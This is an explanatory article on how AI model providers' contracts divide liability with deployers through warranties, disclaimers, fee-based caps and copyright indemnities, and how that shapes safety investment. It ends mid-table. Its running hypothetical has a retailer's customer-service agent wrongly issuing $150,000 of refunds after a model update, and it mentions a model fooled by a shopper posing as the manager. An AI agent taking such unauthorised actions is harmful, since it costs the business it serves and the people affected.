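# How AI model contracts divide liability between providers and deployers, and what that does to safety investment

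## The parties, the documents and the clauses that move losses

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train large AI models and sell access to them. Most business buyers use a model over the internet, through a software interface called an API, and never receive a copy of it. They send it text or images, pay by use, and build the answers into their own products. The seller publishes standard terms, which a buyer accepts by clicking a button, signing an order or starting to use the service. Most of the terms deal with fees, privacy and accounts, but a few clauses determine who bears the loss when the model does damage. Those clauses also affect how hard each side tries to prevent the damage.

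### From the provider to the shopper

Suppose an online retailer of household goods uses another company's model to build a customer-service agent, an AI system that takes actions. The agent reads a shopper's message, looks up the order and can refund the shopper's card. The retailer has paid $60,000 for the model over the past twelve months.

The provider is the company that trained the model and sells access to it. The deployer is the business that builds the model into a product or process, in this case the retailer. Most of the contracts call the deployer the "Customer". The end user is the shopper who types to the agent. A third party is someone who is harmed but has signed neither the provider's contract with the retailer nor the retailer's contract with the shopper. For example, a shopper might have a lamp sent to her sister, who has never visited the site. The sister's name and address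 would then be in the order system, and the agent could give them to the wrong person.

Under OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025, end users include anyone who works under the deployer's account or uses the deployer's application, so the retailer's staff and shoppers are all end users. The agreement holds the deployer responsible for what they do. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of late November 2026, also hold the deployer responsible for all activity under its account.

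Real chains are often longer. The retailer might reach an Anthropic model through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, cloud platforms that host models from several companies. It must then follow Amazon's or Google's terms too, and Anthropic takes no responsibility for the platform under its *Service Specific Terms*. Anthropic also cannot ordinarily see conversations on those platforms, which makes misuse hard for it to stop, though it reserves a right to review conversations with certain models that it designates.

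The retailer might instead buy a finished chatbot from a software vendor and never deal with the provider. *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts*, from the contract database Law Insider, lists three software agreements in which the vendor binds its customers to the latest version of Anthropic's commercial terms. Under such an agreement the retailer takes on the duties in those terms, but it is much less clear whether it also benefits from the promises Anthropic made to the vendor.

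### The documents and their order

An AI model contract is a set of documents, some of them web pages that the provider can edit. The main agreement holds the general rules, including nearly all the clauses on liability. Service-specific terms add rules for particular products, such as fine-tuning or features still in testing. The usage policy lists forbidden or restricted uses, and Anthropic's also includes extra requirements for high-risk uses. The documentation is the technical manual. The order form records what the buyer has bought, for how long and at what price. The contract usually also includes a data processing addendum, which OpenAI (2025) makes part of its Services Agreement.

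A developer who uses Google's Gemini models through the API accepts both the general Google APIs terms and the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026). A separate policy on prohibited uses also applies, as do the payment sections of Google's cloud contract if the use is paid.

The documentation creates obligations for both the provider and the deployer. OpenAI promised in its 2025 agreement that its services would match the documentation in all material respects. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require the deployer to use the API as the documentation directs. A sentence in the documentation can therefore help the retailer prove that the provider broke its promise, or help the provider show that the retailer misused the product.

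If documents conflict, OpenAI's 2025 agreement gave priority to the order form, followed by the service-specific terms, the main agreement and then the policies. It also listed the service-specific terms among the policies, so they could rank second or fourth, but the current service terms remove most of the doubt by stating that they override the main agreement. OpenAI has since replaced the 2025 agreement, but the edition for US government buyers, which the General Services Administration approved in April 2026, keeps the same ranking. Anthropic also lets its service-specific terms override the main ones. Under the enterprise agreement of xAI, the company behind the Grok models, the main agreement overrides the order form unless the form provides otherwise. A concession that the retailer's lawyer wrote into an order form could therefore bind OpenAI but not xAI.

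The ranking can change how much the retailer can recover. Under Anthropic's main terms, the most it could recover for an ordinary breach is its $60,000 of fees. For any feature the retailer uses that Anthropic labels as beta, the service-specific terms apply instead, and the limit is $1,000.

Many businesses print their own conditions on the purchase orders they send to suppliers, but OpenAI's 2025 agreement makes those conditions void. Courts often interpret an unclear clause against the party that wrote it. Anthropic's terms exclude that rule by treating neither side as the drafter.

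The reader also needs the right version of each document. Anthropic can change its commercial terms on 30 days' notice, or immediately to follow a change in the law, but never retroactively. Google Cloud (2026) lists four rounds of changes to its terms between 22 April and 8 June 2026, one of which renamed Vertex AI. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, later updates mostly did not affect a signed order form, but deployers that bought through an automated ordering page did not have this protection. A sensible and easy habit for the retailer is to save a dated copy of every document on the day it orders and again at each renewal.

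### Consumer, business and negotiated terms

Providers have separate terms for individuals. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover the Claude chat app and other products for individuals, while its commercial terms exclude consumer use. Google restricts the Gemini API to professional or business purposes. OpenAI's current Services Agreement covers businesses and developers, and other documents cover consumers. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company terms. Which terms apply therefore depends on the product as well as the person using it. If a member of the retailer's staff pastes a complaint into a personal Claude account, the consumer terms apply to that conversation, whatever the retailer has agreed for its agent.

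A large buyer can ask for changes to the business terms, but outsiders can rarely see how often providers agree or what they agree to. OpenAI's 2025 agreement barred each side from making any public statement about the agreement without the other's written permission. Securities filings occasionally reveal part of a contract. In a 2021 filing, the satellite company Planet published a Google Cloud order form for general cloud services, but it blacked out the most interesting parts, the support options and the contacts.

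In its terms for US federal agencies, OpenAI dropped the buyer's duty to cover claims that outsiders bring against OpenAI. It also accepted that its cap on damages does not apply to death or injury caused by its own negligence, and that both parties must sign any material change to the terms. The first concession is limited because the agency instead promises that its applications will not give rise to outside claims against OpenAI. OpenAI could still seek damages if the agency breaks that promise, though the cap now generally applies to them. Anthropic has also adapted its commercial terms for federal buyers.

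These documents show that the standard wording can be changed. They are weak evidence of what changes a retailer could get, because OpenAI and its government buyers attribute the changes to procurement law, which doesn't apply to a retailer's purchases.

### What each clause does to the retailer

Suppose the provider updates its model on a Friday. Over the weekend the agent refunds 3,000 orders that nobody returned, at an average of $50 each, for a total of $150,000. The retailer switches the agent off and loses another $40,000 in profit while shoppers wait for answers. Its total loss is $190,000.

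A *warranty* is a contractual promise that something is true or will work, and breaking it gives the other side a claim for damages. If the provider warranted that the model would behave as documented and the model did not, the retailer can claim damages without proving that anyone was careless. Without a warranty, the retailer needs another ground for its claim, such as negligence.

A *disclaimer* is a clause stating that the provider makes no such promise, often in the words "as is". The law adds unwritten promises to some sales, for example that a product is fit for its ordinary purpose. A disclaimer generally removes those promises, which the retailer could otherwise at least argue for.

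*Consequential damages* are losses that a failure causes indirectly, and most of these contracts exclude them. The exclusion prevents the retailer from claiming its $40,000 of lost profit, which it could otherwise claim if it could prove the loss. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers the $150,000 of refunds. The retailer would argue that they resulted directly from a faulty service. The provider would answer that the refunds were paid only because the retailer had connected the model to its payment system, which makes them an indirect loss too.

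A *liability cap* limits the damages one party can owe the other under the contract. Anthropic sets it at the previous twelve months' fees. If the retailer wins every argument so far, it could recover its full $190,000 loss without a cap, but only $60,000 with a cap like Anthropic's. The cap also protects the retailer if the provider has a claim against it.

An *indemnity* is a promise to defend someone against a third party's claim and pay what is awarded. Under an output indemnity, the provider covers claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property. If a publisher sues the retailer because the agent's replies copied the publisher's buying guide, the provider pays for the lawyers and the judgment, which the retailer would otherwise pay for. A customer indemnity can make the retailer pay for a claim against the provider, which the contract would not otherwise require. Anthropic's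 current terms and OpenAI's 2025 terms both exclude indemnities from the cap, so an indemnity can shift losses far larger than a year's fees.

### People who signed nothing

These clauses bind only the companies that agreed to them. Anthropic's cap covers negligence as well as breach of contract, so the retailer cannot avoid it by suing for negligence instead. The woman with the lamp, however, has not agreed to any limit on her claim. If the agent gives her address to a man she is hiding from, she can sue the retailer, the provider or both, and neither can use the cap against her. She might well lose, since she still has to show that the law makes one of them responsible.

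She gains nothing from the contract either. OpenAI stated in 2025 that its agreement gives outsiders no rights, so she could not sue if OpenAI breached a warranty it had made to the retailer. The shopper, by contrast, may have accepted the retailer's terms of sale, which may limit what she can claim from the retailer but do not usually contain any promise to the provider.

The contract matters again after the injured outsider wins her case. If she collects from the provider, a customer indemnity may let the provider recover the money from the retailer, but only if the retailer has it. A company too poor to pay the damages it owes is *judgment-proof*, and its indemnity is worth little. The loss then stays with the provider, or with the outsider if she sued only the retailer.

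### Who could have prevented it

Lawyers and economists use *care* to mean anything a party spends or does to make harm less likely or less severe. The retailer takes care when it requires a person to approve any refund over $100, or halts all refunds once the day's total passes some limit. The provider takes care when it tests an update before release, or trains the model to resist a shopper who pretends to be the store manager.

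The *least-cost avoider* is the party that can prevent a given harm most cheaply, so it varies with the harm. The retailer could most cheaply have prevented most of the weekend's damage, because a daily limit on refunds would have taken a programmer only a few hours to add, and only the retailer knows what a normal day's refunds look like. The provider is better placed to fix a model that believes anyone who claims to be the manager, since it can repair the model once for all deployers instead of leaving each to build its own defence. The woman with the lamp could not have prevented either problem, whatever she spent.

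A contract can therefore fail in two ways. It may leave the loss with someone other than the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented it most cheaply. Or it may assign the loss to that party without prompting it to act, because it does not see the risk, or is judgment-proof and expects never to pay.

A refund limit set by the retailer or a test of the update by the provider could have reduced the weekend's losses, but neither company can easily monitor the other's work. Economists call this problem *two-sided moral hazard*. Protecting either party from losses weakens its reason to take care. If the retailer bears the whole $190,000, it has a strong reason to set a refund limit, but the provider's reason to test the next update has to come from outside the contract.

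## Reading the warranties, disclaimers and liability caps

To recover any of its $190,000 for breach of contract, the retailer first has to find a promise that the provider broke. Most agreements put the warranties near the end, just before the disclaimer and the cap. The retailer also has a claim if the provider broke a promise made under another heading, such as confidentiality or security.

### What Anthropic promises

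Anthropic warrants in its commercial terms that it has authority to enter into the contract and that doing so will not violate its own corporate rules. Neither warranty covers how the model behaves. The retailer, as the buyer, gives the same two warranties and adds a third, that it has the rights it needs to send its inputs to the model.

Anthropic supplies its services and outputs "as is" and "as available". It rejects the main unwritten promises by name, including merchantability (that a product is fit for ordinary use) and fitness for a particular purpose (that it suits a need the seller knew about). It also disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate, complete or free of errors.

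An earlier clause makes the retailer responsible for deciding, before it uses or shares outputs, whether they suit its purpose and which ones a person should review. The retailer must also warn shoppers not to rely on factual statements without checking them. These duties suit a chatbot fairly well but an agent badly, because an agent's output may be an instruction to refund a card, which the retailer's software carries out within a second. If the retailer let refunds through without human review, Anthropic could argue that the retailer chose to do so and should bear the result.

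Anthropic does promise to comply with the laws that apply to its provision of the service, to protect the retailer's confidential information with at least reasonable care, and not to train models on the retailer's inputs and outputs. If Anthropic carelessly leaked the shoppers' conversations, the retailer would have a claim. The promise to obey the law may become more valuable as legislatures write safety duties for AI companies, because a provider that broke such a duty could also breach its contracts. The retailer would still have to show that the violation caused its loss.

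Sales material adds very little to the buyer's warranties. Anthropic's terms state that they and the documents they incorporate are the parties' entire understanding. Under Google Cloud's terms of service, the customer also gives up any remedy for statements outside the agreement, even negligent ones. A benchmark score or demonstration therefore gives the retailer no warranty to sue on, even if it persuaded the retailer to buy.

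### A promise tied to the documentation

OpenAI's promise that its services will match their documentation is a real but narrow performance warranty. Suppose the documentation describes a setting that makes the model reply in a fixed data format. An update breaks the setting, and a retailer's software misreads refund amounts as a result. The retailer has a good claim, as long as it was using the service in line with the agreement.

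If the model fills in every field correctly but approves refunds that nobody is owed, its behaviour probably doesn't contradict anything in a manual that explains how to call it. In the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI also disclaimed any promise that the service would meet the customer's requirements, that content would be accurate or that OpenAI would correct defects. The current agreement contains the same disclaimer, according to ConductAtlas.

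OpenAI writes the documentation, so it controls how much it promises. A specific statement about reliability would help deployers design around the model's weaknesses, but it would also give them grounds to sue. The warranty therefore gives OpenAI a mild reason to keep its documentation vague on the points that matter for safety.

The agreement also requires OpenAI to notify the customer if an update materially reduces the service's functionality. The customer then has five business days to give 30 days' notice that it is leaving. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026) quotes this termination right from the current text. The right lets the retailer leave, but doesn't compensate it for losses from the bad weekend.

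### How the claim shrinks

Anthropic's exclusion of consequential damages covers lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data, as well as the cost of buying substitute services. If the retailer had hired an agency to answer shoppers while the agent was off, it probably could not recover the agency's fees either. Even if the refunds count as a direct loss, the cap limits the claim to $60,000.

But the retailer reaches the cap only if it has a valid claim, and under Anthropic's terms it probably has no claim in contract at all. Anthropic never promised that the model would approve only proper refunds, so a wrong approval breaks no promise. Someone who turns straight to the cap might think that the provider has put $60,000 at stake. For a bad output the figure is likely to be zero, unless the retailer can prove something outside the contract, such as negligence, and even then the cap applies. (The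 law does override some disclaimers and caps.)

In a negotiation, the retailer should therefore ask for a modest warranty about refunds, which could be worth $60,000 after a weekend like this one, even with the cap unchanged. Doubling the cap to $120,000 without that warranty would not help it.

The cap also depends on timing. A retailer that spends $5,000 a month has paid only $5,000 after its first month, so the cap is lowest when the agent is newest and least tested. OpenAI counts the twelve months back from the event that caused the liability. Anthropic refers only to the "previous 12 months" and doesn't specify the date to count back from. If the retailer dropped the agent after the bad weekend and brought its claim more than a year later, Anthropic could argue that the relevant fees were zero, though an arbitrator might well prefer to count from the date of the incident.

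Fees are a poor measure of possible damage. A fee-based cap is the same for a company that pays $60,000 to have a model tag its product photographs and one that pays $60,000 for an agent that can issue card refunds.

### Four contracts compared

The big cloud platforms promise no more about performance than Anthropic does. Amazon Web Services (AWS, 2026) gives no warranties of any kind in its customer agreement, last updated on 1 June 2026. Google Cloud warrants only its authority to contract and its compliance with the law.

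| Contract and date of text | Performance warranty | Cap | What the cap does not limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, late November 2026 | None | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Indemnities |
| OpenAI, May 2025 for the warranty, January 2026 for the rest | Services match the documentation in all material respects | Total paid in the 12 months before the event | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities, the customer's payment obligations |
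| Google Cloud, mid-2025 | None | Fees paid in the 12 months before the event for the relevant group of services; $5,000 for free services | Fraud, indemnities, infringement of the other side's intellectual property, payment obligations, anything the law does not allow a contract to limit |
| AWS, June 2026 | None | Amount paid in the preceding 12 months for the services that gave rise to the liability | Indemnities, payment obligations, anything the law does not allow a contract to limit |

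Google has amended its agreement since mid-2025. Google Cloud's list of changes, which runs to mid-2026, includes only one change to the liability cap, the addition of Google's Workspace office software. The latest version of the agreement is dated 12 October 2026. ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms* describes that version's main changes as new restrictions on AI agents.

Small differences in wording can change the cap substantially. Suppose the retailer pays one company $400,000 a year for ordinary cloud hosting and $60,000 for the model. AWS counts only fees for the services that gave rise to the liability, which suggests a cap of $60,000. Google counts fees for its cloud platform as a group, so the cap could be $460,000. But neither company gives a performance warranty, so the retailer may not have a successful claim to which the higher cap would apply.

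OpenAI is the only one of the four that lifts the cap for gross negligence, carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes the exception from the current agreement. In the 2025 text, gross negligence also removed the exclusion of consequential damages. If OpenAI had released Friday's update knowing that it failed basic tests, the retailer could try to recover the whole $190,000. The exception gives OpenAI a contractual reason to avoid the worst conduct, but it doesn't cover ordinary carelessness, and the retailer would need records of OpenAI's testing to prove its case. A grossly negligent retailer would also lose the protection of the cap.

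OpenAI's 2025 agreement excluded indirect losses and capped liability, but the list of exceptions to the cap was shorter than the list of exceptions to the exclusion. If OpenAI broke its security commitments, the retailer could claim lost profits but could recover no more than a year's fees in total. If the retailer broke the restrictions on use, OpenAI could claim indirect losses from the retailer, up to the same limit. A reader who finds an exception in one clause therefore has to check whether it also appears in the other.

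In 2025, OpenAI accepted no liability for features still in testing, "despite anything to the contrary" in the agreement. On its face, that wording overrides even the exception for gross negligence. Anthropic accepts liability of up to $1,000 for its beta features.

Cloud companies also publish service level agreements, in which they promise, for example, that a service will be available for a set share of the time. AWS excludes damages for downtime but preserves the service credits these agreements provide. Those credits would not help the retailer, because its agent was available and issuing refunds all weekend.

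A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines gets even less protection. Under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that some developers use for their models, the developer gives no warranty and excludes all liability. Replacing that exclusion with a cap based on fees would make little difference, since the download is usually free.

### How common these terms are

The best available figures on the wider market are from 2025 and come from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies technology contracts. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* uses TermScout's data to compare a sample of AI vendors' contracts with ordinary contracts for software as a service (SaaS), which customers rent over the internet.

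| Term | AI vendors | SaaS vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor caps its own liability | 88% | 81% |
| Contract caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Vendor warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Vendor commits to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

A third of the AI vendors also offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims. Liability caps are almost as common in ordinary software contracts as in AI contracts. The warranties differ more, with ordinary software vendors about two and a half times as likely as AI vendors to promise that the product would do what the manual describes.

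These percentages need some caution. Mack thanks TermScout for access to data from thousands of technology agreements, but does not give the number of AI contracts in the sample or name the vendors. She also writes that AI vendors often cap their liability at fixed amounts below industry norms, but does not give a typical amount. The four contracts above all base the cap on a year's fees instead of a fixed sum, limit both sides' liability and include some intellectual property indemnity. A retailer that buys a chatbot from a small vendor could easily get worse terms on those points than the vendor got from its own model provider.

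Consumers get no better warranties. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the terms of six chatbots from the position of a consumer in the European Union: Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat and ChatGPT. The researchers used archived copies of 21 documents, dated 6 November 2025. Two people checked each service's terms against 59 questions, and a colleague with experience of legal terms settled their disagreements.

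None of the six companies gave any assurance about performance, stability or accuracy, and all six disclaimed warranties. All could change the service without notice. They made users solely responsible for outputs but offered no guidance on how to meet that responsibility. Paying customers got the same terms as free users.

The study covers consumer terms, so it is only indirect evidence about the retailer's contract. But it found that providers leave the warranties out for consumers too, even in a market where consumer protection law restricts unfair terms. This weakens the explanation that providers leave them out because business buyers can look after themselves.

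The pattern also predates AI agents. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) compared the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI as of 25 October 2023. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, was arguing against a version of the EU's AI Act that would have placed duties only on the companies at the end of the supply chain. Supporters of that version expected those companies to demand safety guarantees from the model developers, but the institute found no sign of such guarantees. All five developers supplied their services "as is", disclaimed warranties and excluded most kinds of damages. According to the paper's text, all five also capped their liability at $200 or the price paid, but its table marks only four as doing so.

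Terms for businesses look somewhat better now, partly because the comparison uses a different document. The institute examined OpenAI's general terms of use, but OpenAI's *Business Terms* of 14 November 2023, three weeks later, already contained both the documentation warranty and the cap of twelve months' fees. Anthropic has made a clearer change. In 2023 it required business customers to cover essentially any claim related to their access to its models, even if they had followed its terms, and its current customer indemnity is narrower. Its position on performance is the same as in 2023, although its models have improved greatly.

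### The case for the providers

Providers have a reasonable argument for these terms. The same model might summarise a cookery book for one customer and approve refunds for another. The provider doesn't choose the instructions, connected tools or spending limits, and often doesn't know them. According to Mack, vendors also argue that a rigid warranty makes little sense for a product whose answers are partly probabilistic.

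Providers would also have to charge for the risk. Suppose the retailer makes three million calls to the model each year at two cents each, for its $60,000 annual bill. If a weekend loss of $190,000 happens about once in twenty years, covering it in full would cost the provider an average of $9,500 a year. That would add about 16% to the retailer's bill, or a third of a cent per call, before any margin for uncertainty.

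The company that tags photographs makes as many calls as the retailer but has almost nothing to lose. If the provider cannot tell the two customers apart, it has to raise both prices by about 8%. The photograph company then pays for half of the retailer's risk and may move to a cheaper provider, while the retailer gets cheap cover and has less reason to set a refund limit. Anthropic's terms describe the limits on liability as "an essential basis of the bargain", and on this view the customer has already been compensated through a lower price.

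A single bad update could also hit every customer at once. If 10,000 retailers each lost $190,000 on the same weekend, they would lose $1.9 billion in total. Insurers can spread the cost of independent accidents across many customers fairly easily, but simultaneous losses are much harder to cover.

These are strong arguments against unlimited liability and against a promise that every output will be right, but they are weaker as a defence of promising nothing about the model's behaviour. A product that sometimes fails can still carry a warranty about how often it fails, and Mack suggests tying warranties to specific performance measures. Pandit and colleagues point out that outputs depend on both the model and the user's input, and that the provider alone determines the model. The provider could promise to test each update before release even if it knew nothing about refund limits. The risk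 of $1.9 billion in losses over one weekend makes that test more valuable, because catching one failure before release would protect all 10,000 retailers.

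## Reading the copyright and patent indemnity

Providers promise very little about how a model behaves, but the large ones agree to cover one kind of loss, from third-party claims that a business customer's output infringes intellectual property. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS do not apply the liability cap to this indemnity, so it can be worth more to the retailer than the rest of the contract.

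The risk arises because a model learns from text, much of it under copyright, and sometimes reproduces passages. Suppose the retailer also has the agent write buying guides for its website. A publisher recognises its sentences in one guide and sues, and the lawyers and settlement cost $300,000. The provider may well pay, but only if the retailer has met a list of conditions.

### How the promise changed direction in 2023

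In early 2023, most of the indemnities came from customers. Zuva, a legal software company, compared the public terms of 13 products, including its own, in April and May of that year. OpenAI, Anthropic, Midjourney and Stability AI all required users to indemnify them and offered no indemnity in return. Cohere was the only one of the five model developers whose terms protected both sides. Zuva worried that courts might find that the models infringed copyright, and that users would then be liable too. It acknowledged that big customers had probably negotiated better terms.

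OpenAI's business terms of 28 August 2023 went a little further. They covered claims that the service itself infringed, up to the ordinary cap, but excluded claims arising from the customer's content, which included the model's output. The customer also had to indemnify OpenAI against claims about that content. Under those terms the retailer would have paid its own $300,000 and might have had to pay for OpenAI's defence too if the publisher had sued both companies.

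This changed within four months. On 7 September, Microsoft (2023) offered to defend commercial customers of its Copilot assistants, starting on 1 October. In October, Google Cloud promised to cover claims about its training data and generated output. OpenAI's terms of 14 November added training data to the indemnity, stopped excluding output and removed the cap on OpenAI's payments under it. According to *IP indemnity*, a page of posts from the law firm Proskauer, Anthropic announced its own indemnity on 19 December, effective from 1 January 2024.

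Competition probably explains much of this. Proskauer had told businesses comparing AI tools to check who was responsible for outputs, and called the terms a "key differentiator". Foley (2023), in *Why Microsoft's Copilot Copyright Commitment may not mean much for customers (yet)*, saw Microsoft's move as an attempt to pre-empt obstacles to adoption. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave a simpler reason. He said Microsoft charged customers for the Copilots, so legal trouble from using them should be Microsoft's problem (quoted in Tech Newsday's *Microsoft announces Copilot Copyright Commitment*, 2023).

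Copyright lawsuits against AI developers were already pending, which gave buyers a specific reason to ask for protection. The providers may have been responding to these buyers rather than to one another, and the dates alone don't show which. But OpenAI took only eleven weeks to replace a capped indemnity that excluded output with an uncapped one that covered it, so providers can evidently accept liability for large and uncertain losses when enough buyers care about protection.

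### The current conditions

The table compares the main conditions in OpenAI's service terms of 13 November 2026, Anthropic's commercial terms and the Customer Copyright Commitment from Microsoft.

| Issue | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic, late November 2026 | Microsoft, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified or combined output | No cover if anyone modified the output or used it with products from outside OpenAI | No cover to the extent that the claim arises from the change or combination | No cover if the customer knows, or should know, that its changes or use are likely to infringe |
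| Filters and safety features | No cover if the customer or its end users disabled, ignored or did not use a relevant feature | No separate condition | The customer must leave them on, and must add any safeguards that Microsoft's documentation requires |
| Inputs | The customer and its end users need the right to use them | No cover to the extent that the claim arises from them | The customer needs sufficient rights to use them |
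| Known infringement | No cover if the customer or its end users knew or should have known | No cover if the customer knew or reasonably should have known | No cover if the customer knew or should have known |
| Trademarks used in trade | No cover | No cover | No cover |

OpenAI's sixth exclusion removes cover for output that comes from another company's content. Beta services and Prompt-to-Voice, which creates synthetic voices, have no indemnity. OpenAI gives the output indemnity to API customers and to "Enterprise" customers, whom it defines as users of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare. The definition omits ChatGPT Business, so a small retailer whose staff write guides with it may not have the same protection.

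Anthropic's indemnity covers the customer's paid use of the service, the data used to train the model and the outputs. It applies to any intellectual property right, including patents, but excludes the use of a patented method contained in an output. Anthropic defends the retailer if a patent holder claims that Claude itself uses a patented method. But it does not cover the retailer for running a warehouse route-planning program that Claude wrote if the program uses someone's patented method. OpenAI's six exclusions don't mention patents, so the retailer has a better argument for coverage under OpenAI's indemnity, at least until it edits the program or connects it to its own warehouse software.

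Anthropic also excludes claims to the extent that they arise from the customer's "violations of law". Copyright infringement is a violation of law, so a literal reading of this exclusion would remove most of the indemnity. An arbitrator would probably reject that reading because it leaves the indemnity with almost no purpose. The sensible reading is that the exclusion covers other violations, such as breaking into a database to obtain the prompts, but it would be better to write that limit into the clause.

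The indemnity also requires the retailer to tell Anthropic promptly about the publisher's claim, cooperate, and let Anthropic choose the lawyers and run the case. The retailer can reasonably refuse a settlement that requires it to admit wrongdoing or accept a continuing obligation. Anthropic pays for settlements it has approved, so a retailer that pays the publisher $20,000 to drop the claim without that approval may have to bear the cost itself. The indemnity doesn't cover the retailer's own losses, such as the cost of rewriting the guides.

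### Whether ordinary integration counts as combination

Before a shopper reads a guide, the retailer's software inserts current prices, adds product links, shortens long paragraphs and publishes the page through another company's website system. These steps are normal, because an API returns raw text that a business has to put into a page or product.

OpenAI's third exclusion applies if anyone changes the output or uses it with another company's products or services. Read literally, it excludes the retailer's guide from the indemnity for several reasons. It also excludes nearly everything that nearly every API customer does, even though OpenAI offers this indemnity specifically to API customers.

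The retailer would argue that the exclusion applies only if the change or combination caused the infringement. Courts usually avoid interpretations that make a promise worthless, and any doubt may count against OpenAI as the drafter. On this narrower interpretation, the indemnity would still apply, because the publisher's sentences were in the output before the retailer added any prices.

OpenAI can reasonably reply that it knew how to require a causal link and did not do so in the output indemnity. Its main terms of November 2023 excluded claims involving a combination only "to the extent arising from" it, and excluded claims involving the customer's application only if they would not have arisen without it. The retailer may have the better argument overall, because the literal reading would exclude too many claims, but $300,000 is a lot to risk on that argument.

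Anthropic's wording largely avoids the problem. Its exclusion applies only "to the extent" that the claim arises from the modification or combination. The claim over the publisher's sentences does not arise from the product link the retailer added, so Anthropic should still defend it. If the retailer had also added a photograph without permission, Anthropic could refuse to cover the part of the claim about the photograph but would remain responsible for the text.

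Microsoft's commitment has no general exclusion for combinations. But Microsoft calls the commitment's conditions "additional", so the retailer also has to check the exclusions in its underlying licence agreement with Microsoft.

Shoppers who use the retailer's chat agent are end users, and several of OpenAI's exclusions depend on what end users knew or did. If a shopper asks the agent to recite a magazine's lamp guide, OpenAI can argue that an end user knew the output was likely to infringe. If another pastes in a review for the agent to summarize, she may have had no right to use that input. Anthropic's exclusion for known infringement depends only on what its customer, the retailer, knew, but its definition of inputs also includes whatever shoppers submit.

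A publisher is much less likely to notice a reply that one shopper saw than a guide on a public page. The retailer should put most of its effort into the guides, where it also controls the prompts. It should check that it has permission to use the manufacturers' descriptions it feeds to the model, turn on any filter OpenAI offers for copied text, and keep the original output so it can show where the copied sentences came from.

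### Microsoft's required safeguards

Microsoft is the most specific about what a customer has to do. If the retailer meets the conditions, Microsoft defends it against claims over the output, and the retailer no longer has to defend Microsoft against them.

Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* details what customers must do when they use models with adjustable safety settings. In a version whose latest requirements date from May 2024, a retailer that builds on the Azure OpenAI service must include a metaprompt, a standing instruction to the model, that tells it to avoid copyright infringement. The retailer must also test its application for reproduction of other people's content, deal with any significant, continuing problem, keep the test report, and give it to Microsoft if a claim arrives.

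Applications for open-ended writing need two filters in blocking mode. One detects known copyrighted text, and the other detects jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's restrictions. The retailer's agent probably needs the filters if it writes buying guides, but probably not if it only handles refunds. The retailer would be wise to turn both on in either case.

The customer has to prove compliance when it hands over the claim. This is demanding for a small business, and a retailer that ran the tests but lost the report might be unable to do it. But the retailer can work through a list in advance, whereas OpenAI's indemnity refers to "any relevant" safety feature and leaves the customer to figure out which those are.

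Microsoft fixes most of its online terms for the length of a subscription, but it can add new safeguards to the list during that time, and customers generally have six months to adopt them. A retailer that stops checking the list could lose its indemnity without changing its own software.

Two changes in 2026 show how easily a reader can miss a revision to Microsoft's terms. Microsoft added Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, to the covered products on 1 June 2025, according to schneider.im's *Microsoft Copilot Studio*. In June 2026 it deleted the sentence in its product terms that named the tool as covered. SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) found that the cover continued because the page of required safeguards still listed Copilot Studio. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) does not mention the deletion, and its 1 August entry uses only four words to record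 a clarification of the term "Covered Product".

Microsoft's *Glossary* now defines a covered product as a paid Copilot or an OpenAI model that Microsoft sells through Foundry, its catalogue of AI models. Foundry models from other companies, such as Mistral and xAI, fall outside that definition. SAMexpert reports that a business also loses cover for the output of any outside model it connects to Copilot Studio, unless the model runs in Azure OpenAI with the required safeguards. A retailer that switches to a cheaper model could therefore lose the indemnity.

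### Google and Amazon

Google also limits its indemnity to a list of models. As of 22 April 2026, the list covered only the generally available versions of five families of Google's own models on its main AI platform, including Gemini and the image generator Imagen (Google Cloud, 2026). Claude was not on the list, although Google sells access to it. A retailer that uses Claude through Google would have to look to Anthropic for protection, and should check that Anthropic's indemnity covers purchases made through Google.

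In the copy of Google's clause in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, the indemnity applies only to customers who pay for the service, and neither the free tier nor promotional credits count. Google's pre-release features have no indemnity either, according to Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity*. A retailer that builds its first version on free credits therefore has no indemnity while it knows least about how the model behaves.

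Google's clause also excludes output that the customer keeps using after the rightsholder has notified the customer of an infringement claim. If the publisher's letter arrives on Monday and the guide is still online on Friday, Google can refuse to cover the continued use. This condition is sensible because taking down a page is easy for the retailer and limits the harm to the publisher, and anyone can check whether it happened.

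AWS also has a list of indemnified services. It added three on 20 August 2026, including its DevOps Agent and Security Agent, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). The new indemnity covers intellectual property claims over what these agents generate. AWS might have to defend the customer if the DevOps Agent copied another company's code, but this indemnity would not help if the agent took the retailer's website offline.

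### What the conditions reward

The filter conditions will sometimes let providers escape liability, but they also address two-sided moral hazard. A full indemnity protects the retailer from lawsuits, so it removes the retailer's financial reason to avoid them. Making the indemnity conditional on keeping the filter on restores that reason.

Suppose the retailer's chance of facing the $300,000 lawsuit in a given year is 1% with the filter off and 0.6% with it on. Its expected loss is $3,000 a year without the filter and $1,800 with it. The filter occasionally blocks harmless text, which costs the retailer $1,000 a year.

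| Arrangement | Retailer's yearly cost, filter off | Retailer's yearly cost, filter on | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
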